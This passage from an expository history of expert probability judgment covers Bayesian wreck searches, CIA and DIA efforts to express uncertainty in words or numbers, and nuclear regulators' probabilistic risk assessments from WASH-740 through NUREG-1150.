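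The searchers also had to revise the probabilities after a failed search. Suppose they search that square with a method that would find the wreck 80% of the time if it were there. In 100 such searches, the wreck would be in the square 40 times, and they would find it 32 times. The other 68 searches would fail, and the wreck would be in the square in only 8 of those, so a failed search lowers the square's probability to 8/68, or about 0.12. CIMSEC's *Searching for Lost Submarines* describes the same rule in general terms. If p is the square's probability and q is the chance that a search would detect a wreck there, a failed search lowers p to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The probabilities of the other squares all rise by the same factor. A square that stood at 0.2 is now at 0.29, which makes it a better place to look.

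The rule also requires searchers to judge how likely they are to find the wreck if it is in the square they search. If that chance is 30% rather than 80%, the square's probability should fall only to 0.32, and searchers who assume 80% will leave the right place too early. This was a real concern on the *Mizar*. The sonar was poor, the crew had trouble steering the sled that carried the instruments, and the camera worked well but covered only a small patch of seabed at a time. Early in the search it photographed a bent piece of sheet metal. Nobody could be certain that it came from the *Scorpion*, so the team searched elsewhere for months before returning to the area and finding the hull at the end of October.

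The wreck lay within 260 yards of the highest-probability square on Richardson's original map. That result made the method famous, but it is hard to say how much the experts' weights contributed. Bruce Rule, an acoustic analyst, calculates in *Rebutting Conjecture SCORPION Reversed Course Just Before Being Lost* (2013) that the position estimated from the sound recordings was only 1.1 nautical miles from the wreck, and that this position directed the search. The map's highest-probability square was closer, but a single case isn't enough to tell whether that was skill or luck.

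Better evidence came from searches the Navy repeated many times. In the 1970s Stone's firm built a program that used the same ideas to help patrol aircraft find Soviet submarines. For a while the Navy ran it alongside manual planning, and Stone found that searches planned with the program were about twice as likely to detect the submarine. The firm also built a system for planning the US Coast Guard's searches for people and boats adrift. In 2010, after ships had failed to find an Air France jet that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators asked a team that included Stone for a probability map. Searchers using the map found the wreckage in April 2011.

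Bernard Koopman, who founded search theory during the Second World War, objected to subjective probabilities. Stone replied that the theory is hard to apply without them, because nobody has a record of earlier submarines sinking in the same circumstances. The Navy could tolerate the objection, probably because errors in judgmental probabilities do limited harm in a search. A wrong number wastes ship time, but searchers can correct it after the next failed search, and somebody usually finds out eventually where the wreck was.

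### Aids for commanders

Most military decisions give much less feedback. In the 1970s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds new technology for the US military, paid several universities and a consulting firm called Decisions and Designs, Inc. to bring decision analysis to commanders and their staffs.

The program rested partly on laboratory work by the psychologist Ward Edwards. In one experiment, he and a colleague filled one bag with 60 red and 40 blue poker chips and another with 40 red and 60 blue. They chose a bag at random and drew chips from it, returning each chip before the next draw. Someone who sees eight red chips and four blue ones should be about 84% sure the bag is the mostly red one. People's estimates moved in the right direction but not far enough, and many later experiments found the same. Edwards concluded that people should judge what each piece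 of evidence means and then use Bayes's rule to combine those judgments.

In 1976 Decisions and Designs placed two computer programs at a major US military headquarters. One, OPINT, did the arithmetic of a decision analysis for a single choice with one main uncertainty, like the decision to drill a well. In a year, staff officers and analysts applied the two programs to about 45 decisions.

*Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) reviewed this experience and the research behind it. Clinton Kelly, who worked for the firm and oversaw the trial, reported mostly favorable impressions. One staff officer got a recommendation approved in three days, when the usual process took two and a half weeks and fifteen concurrences. A senior commander learned from his intelligence staff's probabilities that he and his staff disagreed about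 which of two events was more likely. But about a third of users could not or would not set up their problem correctly, and users forgot over time why they had chosen particular numbers.

In an exercise at the National War College, student teams with and without the program reached the same general conclusion, but the faculty found the case made by the team that used it far more compelling. The exercise provided no evidence that the program leads to better choices, though a commander might well want such a tool.

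Fischer and colleagues wrote that "no one is in a position to say" whether real decisions had improved, or by how much. A headquarters, like a firm, could not rerun its decisions without the method to compare the results. A good decision can turn out badly, there is often no agreed standard to judge it by, and the decisions that most deserve analysis happen only once. Much of the evidence was therefore anecdotal, and the rest came mainly from laboratories. This was a weak basis for a program that had been running for years. The admission carries more weight because one of the three writers worked for the contractor.

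The firm also built a warning model that tracked 120 signs of a possible attack and gave probabilities for several hostile actions. The intelligence analysts who used it were uneasy about such exact numbers. Fischer and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the "maneuvering room" that words had given them.

Kelly and a colleague, Cameron Peterson, had already shown analysts how widely the probabilities behind the same words could differ. Two analysts had jointly written that a cease-fire was holding but "could be broken in the next week". When Kelly and Peterson asked each of them for a number, it turned out that one had meant a 30% chance of collapse and the other 80%. Neither had known that they disagreed.

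### Sherman Kent's table

The CIA had run into the same trouble more than twenty years earlier. In March 1951 its Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's most authoritative forecasts, called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had taken it to mean about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

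Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, tells this story and describes the remedy that he and a colleague, Max Foster, worked out. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon saw that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers, with five levels:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
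| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who puts the odds at 15% has no phrase to use. Kent reserved "possible" for matters that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could judge, and he forbade adjectives with it, as in "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility."

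Some colleagues welcomed the table and others laughed at it. Kent called his most thoughtful opponents "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". One of the poets said Kent's artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". Phrases such as "may well" let writers convey something about the odds without claiming evidence they don't have, and deleting them makes the writing poorer. Kent thought using such phrases was fudging, but he conceded that there were probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that a carefully chosen "probable" would be wasted on the poets who read it.

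He also admitted a problem with his own scale. A 30% chance of something dangerous matters a great deal, but if an analyst calls it "improbable", the reader will probably stop worrying. Writing "30%" would avoid this because it doesn't sound dismissive.

Kent also knew that officials could force analysts to give precise figures. They would ask how many missiles China would have in several years, and of what type, and when analysts said they couldn't estimate it, the officials threatened to ask somebody who knew less. Analysts once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a nuclear stockpile it did not yet have among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a red warning over the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

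After Foster left, Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary for probability and took to nagging colleagues one at a time. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the CIA's journal, reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement on the rest. In the CIA's *Stating Uncertainties in Intelligence Estimates* (1975), the head of the agency's political research office wrote that Kent had made "heroic efforts" but had not entirely won acceptance for his scheme.

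### The CIA's Bayesian trials

Kent's table helps readers understand what an analyst believes, but it doesn't improve the analyst's judgment. From 1967 some CIA analysts tried to improve their judgments with Edwards's method. Jack Zlotnick, one of them, illustrates its central step in *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* with the example of foreign troops moving up to a border. The analyst judges how much more likely the move would be if war were coming than if it were not, rather than estimating the probability of war directly. If the move would be twice as likely, the odds of war double, so a 10% chance of war becomes about 18%.

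Zlotnick applied the method to the evidence from the Cuban missile crisis and suggested that it might have given earlier warning of Soviet missiles. But he knew how the crisis had ended, which could easily have led him to give too much weight to the reports that turned out to matter.

A fairer test took place in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese forces had been clashing on their border and several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might attack China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, reports that six senior analysts, each from a different CIA office, gave their probabilities of an attack on August 30. The answers were 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%.

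Every week in September, the analysts gave a new probability in the usual way and listed the events that had influenced them. An organizer merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then judged how likely each event would be if an attack were coming and if one were not. Applying Bayes's rule to these judgments gave a second probability, which started from the first week's figure and was updated each week.

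No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had stayed below the ordinary one, so it was closer to the truth. For the sixth, who had begun at 85%, the calculated figure was always higher, and so less accurate. The five lower results are thin evidence for the method, because any procedure that lowers the numbers looks good when nothing happens. Had the Soviet Union attacked, the same five results would have counted against the method. Supporters argued that the calculated figures would then have risen faster than the ordinary ones, but this trial could not test that.

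The trial's clearer benefit was a record of why the analysts disagreed. Before it began, they accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The record showed that the analyst who started at 85% thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking in September had no bearing on war, while another thought it was strong evidence of peace. If the second analyst had judged the visit four times as likely without a coming attack as with one, his 35% would have dropped to about 12%, while his colleague's 85% would not have moved. An official could then have asked both of them about the visit instead of averaging their numbers. Fisk wrote that nobody could say categorically that the method produced better forecasts, but that it provided a kind of accounting for judgment.

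Kelly and Peterson, who brought the same techniques to another intelligence agency, reported that analysts had great trouble with the key question of how likely a troop build-up would be if war were coming. The analysts found it more natural to ask how likely war was, given a build-up, since more troops on a border can cause the incidents that start a war. They also could not fairly take responsibility for a formula's forecast without seeing it, so Kelly and Peterson let them see the result as it developed. Laboratory work suggested, however, that this made their judgments more timid.

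### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

The strongest demand for numbers came from readers in the Pentagon. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces this demand through declassified memoranda. In 1973 Andrew Marshall, who chaired a White House committee on intelligence, told the heads of the agencies that the way they expressed uncertainty was unsatisfactory. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman kept up the pressure for two years, complaining of conclusions without qualifications, limitations hidden in footnotes, and vague phrases such as "it is believed".

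The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, was the most receptive to numerical probabilities. Daniel Graham, its director until the end of 1975, had worked under Kent, and while Graham was director the agency printed Kent's table inside the covers of its estimates. Graham and a colleague, Samuel Wilson, agreed that "if the weatherman could use numbers and be more precise", intelligence analysts could do better too.

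In January 1976 the agency began putting percentages on judgments in some of its reports. Analysts added a letter for their confidence in the sources: A for high, B for medium and C for low. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers of its daily notices, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages and said they had more confidence in the agency's judgment as a result. Few liked the letters.

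In July the agency dropped the letters and put percentages on all major judgments in the notices. The survey was a weak basis for this change, because five out of six readers had not answered and those who did were probably the ones interested in the question. It also asked only whether readers found the numbers useful. The agency knew that the numbers had raised readers' confidence, but not whether that confidence was justified. Kelly and Peterson showed in the same year that the accuracy of such numbers could be checked. They compared analysts' probabilities with what happened and found them fairly realistic, with a slight tendency to overstate the chance that an event would occur.

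The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but he identifies several likely causes. The White House committee had closed in 1976. Ellsworth left office in January 1977, and Wilson, by then the agency's director, left seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had earlier doubted that anyone could express uncertainty explicitly or that doing so would be useful. In the following years, the fallout from congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises took up officials' attention.

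Some analysts warned that a percentage would suggest more precision than the data, or an analyst's hunch, could justify. Don Mathis, who wrote the daily notices, said that the percentages "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the agency did not consistently track their accuracy. Courses were available, but one CIA analyst who took one found no support in his office for using what he had learned.

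Poor tracking probably did the most harm to the experiments with numbers. A record of a few hundred forecasts could have tested the charge of false precision, and good calibration would have justified the analysts' precise figures. Without such a record, supporters could only say that readers liked the numbers, and by 1977 even that was doubtful. In a study for the CIA that year, most of the 97 writers and readers of intelligence interviewed were content with "probably" and "likely", and none cited the experiments with numbers as an example to follow.

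### After Iraq

By the early 1980s one senior officer was complaining that the "poets", who preferred words to numbers, were back in charge. Some estimates still used numbers, though. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space program used a five-step scale, from "very low" for under 10% to "very high" for over 90%. Between 1992 and 1994 at least four national estimates, including ones on Croatia, Iraq and Russia, gave odds or percentages for a key judgment. In each case the estimate's own writers chose to use numbers.

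The agencies returned to the question of how to express uncertainty after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In March 2005 the commission that investigated the failure called for routine ways of "quantifying uncertainty". Soon afterwards national estimates began to carry a box explaining their language. It placed the terms along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly" but gave no percentages.

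The box did separate likelihood from confidence, two ideas that analysts had often blurred. Likelihood is the probability of the event, and confidence, rated high, moderate or low, reflects how good the information behind the judgment is. An analyst might give both a well-tested coin and an untried one a 50% chance of landing heads, but have more confidence in the first estimate. Someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know how well supported an estimate is, and the 1976 letter grades were an early attempt to convey this.

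Officials drafted numerical standards in 2007 and 2008, but the agencies never approved them. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that analysts give numerical probabilities wherever possible, arguing that otherwise nobody could judge the analysts' accuracy over time. Marchio argues in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, his 2026 history of the 1970s reforms, that many of those reforms had disappeared and that officials had to rediscover them after September 11 and the Iraq war. He took part by leading a 2014 rewrite of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis in all American intelligence agencies.

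The revised directive, issued in January 2015, finally gave the agencies a common scale. Analysts must choose their terms from one of its two columns of words:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
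| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale that intelligence analysts use gives each likelihood term a range of probabilities. Unlike Kent's ranges, these leave no gaps between 1% and 99%. The scale is a compromise between Kent's "poets", who preferred words, and his "mathematicians", who preferred numbers, because writers keep their words and readers can look up what they mean. Climate scientists use a similar scale. Analysts are not allowed to put a level of confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader can easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely".

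The drawback is that a reader learns only the band. Suppose a government should evacuate its embassy if the chance of an attack is above 65%. An analyst who thinks the chance is 75% must call the attack "likely", which covers everything from 55% to 80%, so the ambassador can't tell whether to leave. The scale also has no term for anything below 1%, although a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster is ten times as bad as a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

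Bands also make scoring less exact. A reviewer can check whether "likely" events happen between 55% and 80% of the time, but can't tell an analyst who always means 58% from one who always means 78%.

To try to get around this, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, started an experimental prediction market for their staff in 2010. Much as in de Finetti's bet, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The organizers wanted to involve more analysts and to see how useful exact figures might be. The market produced probabilities that anyone could score, as did the forecasting tournaments that the government's intelligence research agency funded in the same decade.

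The market closed in 2020, and the agencies had never made its forecasts a regular part of their reports. The political scientists Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz later interviewed national security professionals to find out why. The interviewees cited bureaucratic politics and ignorance of what such markets could do. They also said that decision makers had little interest in probabilities, which is roughly what the CIA's readers had said in 1977.

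## How did nuclear regulators come to rely on expert probabilities?

Nuclear regulators had to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened, whereas an intelligence analyst who gives an attack a 30% chance usually learns within months whether it came. From the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried several times to put a probability on a reactor disaster, but its staff found the early answers useless. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published a full estimate in 1975 but withdrew its support for the report's summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later revived the method. The NRC now uses such estimates alongside its older engineering rules.

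### Experts who would not give a number

Early reactor designers did not use probabilities. They listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside electric power, and added safety equipment until the plant could withstand each one. They left out events they considered incredible, such as a meteor strike. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history written for the NRC, calls this approach deterministic, but it still depended on judgments about which accidents were credible.

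Engineers relied on distance where they doubted their equipment. In the late 1940s a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping the public away from a reactor by a distance in miles of 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, that is 0.01 × 500 = 5 miles. At Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium for weapons, the resulting exclusion zones extended beyond the site's borders.

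In 1950, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), the committee said that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would settle its concerns. General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to estimate the probability. In 1953 its statistics director proposed decomposition, a method later studies also used. It meant treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link and combining the results. After eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. None of its statisticians or engineers knew both statistics and the reactors, and nobody could think of all the ways a reactor might fail.

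Congress raised the question again in 1957, when deciding how to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. For a report called WASH-740, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a power reactor could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The AEC polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the belief that one could be found.

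Their refusal was reasonable, since no reactor of that kind had yet run for long. But readers still remembered the report's death toll, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to improve the results. The estimated consequences got worse because the newer reactors were larger. The AEC then hired a contractor to show how unlikely the accident was, and Wellock describes two resulting estimates. One, based on the short operating record, showed only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in every 500 years of operation. If the true rate were that high, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. The other combined judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems to estimate a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year, or between one in 100 million and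 one in 10 quadrillion.

Under the most optimistic estimate, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. Under the most pessimistic, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident by now. The AEC's staff judged both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

### Two pumps with one weakness

Multiplying probabilities can easily produce such tiny numbers. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 times. With a third such pump, all three would fail once in a billion times.

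But both pumps may fail because the same careless mechanic serviced them, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables every pump at once. Then all the pumps fail for that reason 1 time in 10,000, however many there are. The chance that two pumps fail separately adds less than one in a million.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
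|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The calculation now depends mostly on the share of failures with a common cause, and plants rarely have enough records to measure it. If the share is 1% instead of 10%, the two-pump figure drops to about 1 in 90,000. Somebody has to judge which share is closer to the truth, and that judgment changes the result more than years of testing single pumps would.

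This problem led to a dispute at the AEC over the system that drops control rods into a reactor to shut it down. General Electric put the chance that the system would fail at less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's technical advisers, called the company's estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany, which supported his view. Wellock reports that experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

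A fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how much equipment a single cause could disable. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could no longer monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs before they could shut it down safely.

### How the Reactor Safety Study built its numbers

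In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Hanauer, who met Rasmussen to plan the work, had asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned that the results would lack precision. The study, known as WASH-1400 or the Reactor Safety Study, took nearly 60 people three years and cost about $3 million.

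Its main tool was the fault tree, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US missile program. The analyst starts with a failure, such as "no emergency water reaches the core", and works backward to its possible causes. When any one of several causes would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation if they are small. When the causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, adjusting for any shared cause. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which start with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works.

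In an invented example, a small pipe breaks once in 100 years of a reactor's operation. The emergency water then fails if both pumps fail (1 in 10,000), if their shared power supply fails (1 in 10,000) or if an operator wrongly switches the pumps off (1 in 1,000). These probabilities add up to 12 in 10,000, so the core overheats with a probability of 0.01 × 0.0012 = 0.000012 a year, or about once in 83,000 years.

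Five sixths of that risk comes from the operator, so better training would do more good than a third pump. But a fault tree can include only the failures somebody thought of. An analyst who forgot about the operator would have calculated a frequency of once in 500,000 years, and nothing in the arithmetic would have revealed the mistake.

The team applied the method in full to two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Where equipment records were sparse, it relied on expert judgment. It also needed probabilities for human errors, but no data bank recorded how often an operator under stress misreads a dial.

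The AEC's leaders hoped that the study would supersede WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted studying consequences and joked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He agreed to go ahead in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a meltdown that seriously harmed people's health at one in a million. Rasmussen had hardly begun work on the fault trees, so that figure was mostly a guess.

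The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the one in a million that officials had been repeating for two decades. But the consequences of most meltdowns looked much smaller than in WASH-740. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the team's fault-tree analysis found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. The AEC had wanted reassurance, so the unwelcome findings are some evidence that the team was not simply working toward its sponsor's conclusion.

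### The NRC withdraws its support

The study's summary was much more reassuring than its analysis. At Ramey's urging, the study compared nuclear accidents with familiar risks, and the summary included charts comparing reactors with air crashes, hurricanes and earthquakes. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that this comparison hid the uncertainty in the reactor figure, which depended on uncertain failure rates and on how well the team had imagined possible accidents, whereas poker odds follow from the make-up of the deck.

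In 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the study and told the NRC that many people thought it gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it, and they reported in September 1978 after a year's work. They praised fault trees and said the study had made reactor safety a more rational subject. But they judged that it greatly understated its uncertainties, because of poor data, weak treatment of common causes and faulty statistics. They also criticized its handling of fires, earthquakes and human error, and thought it too optimistic about how quickly people near a plant could evacuate. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by Wellock, quotes their complaint about the summary's "soothing tones".

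The review's members could not tell whether the figure of one in 17,000 was too low or too high, and Lewis told the commissioners that he could learn nothing useful from it about the safety of existing reactors.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told its staff not to use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. *The New York Times* reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, but the NRC still said the work contained important insights. Tom Murley, who later ran the office that oversees reactors, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

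### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut off the normal supply of cooling water. An unauthorized maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, though the control panel indicated that it had. Coolant drained away for more than two hours. The operators misread what was happening and shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, and people outside received no significant dose.

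This was a small leak made worse by human error, one of the kinds of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked among the most important. The team had expected the containment to hold in such an accident, but it had not described the exact sequence. Its fault trees for Surry included no case in which operators turned off the pumps because they misread a meter, and Surry's reactor came from a different manufacturer.

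The accident therefore supported the ranking of dangers more than the probability. American power reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If a meltdown happens once in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one that early was only about 2% or 3%. One accident can't settle whether the estimate was right, but this one hardly supports it.

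The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) reports that a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both called for more probabilistic risk assessment, which builds estimates from chains of possible failures. The inquiry complained that the agency had been slow to use what Rasmussen's team had found four years earlier, in 1975. Over the next decade the NRC encouraged every plant to use probabilistic risk assessment to look for its own weak points. In 1988 it also issued a rule on the complete loss of electric power, a danger that Rasmussen's team had ranked high.

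The method's purpose had also changed. Before 1979 its sponsors wanted a number that would convince the public that reactors were safe, and critics attacked it. Afterward engineers used the method mainly to decide what to fix. For that they mostly needed to know which failures contributed most to the risk, and an error that affects all the estimates equally does not change the ranking.

### Ten steps for five plants

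The NRC still needed a better answer to the charge that it had understated its uncertainties. In the 1980s it commissioned a new study of five plants, known by its report number, NUREG-1150. According to *Severe Accident Risks*, the study's final report (1990), the agency published a first draft in 1987, changed it substantially after criticism, and submitted a second draft to two peer reviews. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, written by the designers of the study's formal procedure for consulting experts, explains that the procedure was a response to the Lewis review and to a later committee that examined the 1987 draft.

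Experiments could not answer many of the analysts' questions. When a core overheats, for example, its zirconium reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen, which can explode and break open the containment. Nobody could melt full-size reactors to measure how much hydrogen forms. Harper, Breeding and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* the team's ten-step process for putting such questions to panels of specialists.

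The staff first selected the issues, mainly questions that were highly uncertain and could change the estimated risk. The panels could add or remove issues. The staff asked utilities, reactor manufacturers, national laboratories, consulting firms and a state safety department to nominate experts. They wanted people with different backgrounds and views, and they meant to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings.

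That exclusion was not strict, since the panel on events inside the reactor vessel included an engineer from Westinghouse, which had built some of the reactors under study. In another case, the staff were stricter with a pump manufacturer's employee who knew things about the pump that the panel did not. They let him testify but kept him off the panel, so that the members could use his information and decide for themselves how far to trust him (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992, *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*).

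In the third step, the experts spent half a day learning how to express beliefs as probabilities and which errors are common, including anchoring and overconfidence. They took home a quiz with 16 quantities to estimate. Most of the experts were overconfident, as the trainers had expected, and seeing their own mistakes gave them a reason to widen their ranges.

Plant analysts then presented the issues and suggested ways to break each one into simpler parts. They usually left out their own probabilities so that the experts wouldn't anchor on them. Experts could reject the suggested breakdown and make their own. The experts studied reports and ran calculations for two or three months, then met again to argue over their analyses, which led some to revise their work.

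After the discussion, the experts normally gave their probabilities separately, so that a dominant colleague could not pressure them to agree. A specialist in probability and an analyst who knew the plant interviewed each expert for about two hours, using a method much like the one developed at Stanford. They wrote down the expert's reasoning as well as the numbers. The staff then combined the judgments, sent the written accounts back to the experts for correction and published them. If an expert did not reply, the staff assumed approval, which a few experts may not have intended.

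The staff gave every expert equal weight. Cooke and others favor giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The staff also combined the experts' whole distributions instead of asking them to agree on a figure. Suppose one expert thinks that between 10% and 20% of the zirconium will react, and another thinks between 50% and 60%. Equal weighting gives each range a 50% chance, and the computer simulates the accident many times with values drawn from both. If the containment would burst only in the higher range, the results show that the risk depends on which expert is right.

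Harper and colleagues said that they were not looking for a best estimate and that the true risk could lie outside their ranges. The study put the chance of core damage at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant per year. The study was the agency's most careful treatment of expert opinion so far, but the staff had no actual meltdowns to check the experts' answers against, and the procedure could not make up for that. The procedure did let outsiders see what each expert had assumed, although the reports identified the panelists only as Expert A, Expert B and so on.

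### Earthquakes, buried waste and broken pipes

In the 1980s, two studies of earthquakes in the eastern United States used essentially the same data and got significantly different results. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, paid by the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, paid by utilities, had each asked experts how strongly the ground might shake at dozens of reactor sites. Reviewers traced the difference mainly to how each group had combined its experts' answers. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), the NRC's guidance on nuclear waste, recounts the episode.

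That guidance concerned a proposed repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which would have to contain radioactive waste for thousands of years. The Department of Energy, which wanted to build it, planned to rely heavily on expert opinion. The NRC's staff feared that the department would ask experts for numbers to avoid the expense of drilling and measuring. Critics had also faulted the department for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors.

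The guidance tells applicants to consider a formal elicitation when they can't reasonably get data, when large uncertainties affect whether the site complies with the rules, when several theories fit the evidence, or when somebody must judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption really is. It does not accept elicitation as a substitute for data that the applicant could reasonably collect.

Its nine steps largely follow the reactor study, with a few changes aimed at accountability. The reactor study had allowed experts to remain anonymous, but here they must be willing to have their names made public beside their judgments and to disclose conflicts of interest. Applicants must document each expert's view before combining it with others, and show how dissenting views would affect the design or its performance. If new data appear that could change the experts' minds, the applicant should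 update the results.

The guidance was not binding. Applicants could use another method if they justified it, and a good procedure did not guarantee that the NRC would accept the conclusions. If opponents contested the license, a panel of judges would decide how much weight the experts' answers deserved. The staff could say only that a flawed procedure would cast serious doubt on the answers. This claim was modest but sensible, because experts can follow all nine steps and still give wrong answers about the mountain.

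The NRC later used elicitation to estimate how often reactor pipes of different sizes break. Small leaks occur often enough to count, but breaks in the largest pipes are too rare. Every plant must have cooling systems that can cope with a sudden break in its largest pipe, and the industry wanted to know whether such a rare event justified the expense.

People have no feeling for probabilities like one in ten million, so asking an expert for one directly is nearly hopeless. The organizers instead asked for ratios to a base case. For example, if records suggest that a certain small pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, an expert who judges a larger pipe a hundred times less likely to break is estimating one break in a million years. A reviewer for the NRC found the procedure sound and praised the use of ratios and the practice questions that trained experts to avoid overconfidence. Ratios are easier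 to judge, but any error in the base case carries over into the estimate.

### Predicted and observed accidents

Critics have continued to attack the numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that has long campaigned for stricter nuclear safety, argued that risk studies assume plants are built and maintained as designed, even though inspectors keep finding that they are not. The NRC's staff largely conceded this weakness. When they proposed a policy on risk assessment in 1994, they listed design and construction errors, human error and a plant's safety culture among the things the method handled badly.

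Power reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate of one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years held for all of them, we would expect slightly more than one meltdown. There have been five major ones: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. At that rate, the chance of five or more would be under 1% if meltdowns were independent.

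But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so treating them as independent repeats the mistake with the two pumps. Counting three accidents instead of five reactors raises the chance to about 12%, which casts some doubt but is far from a refutation.

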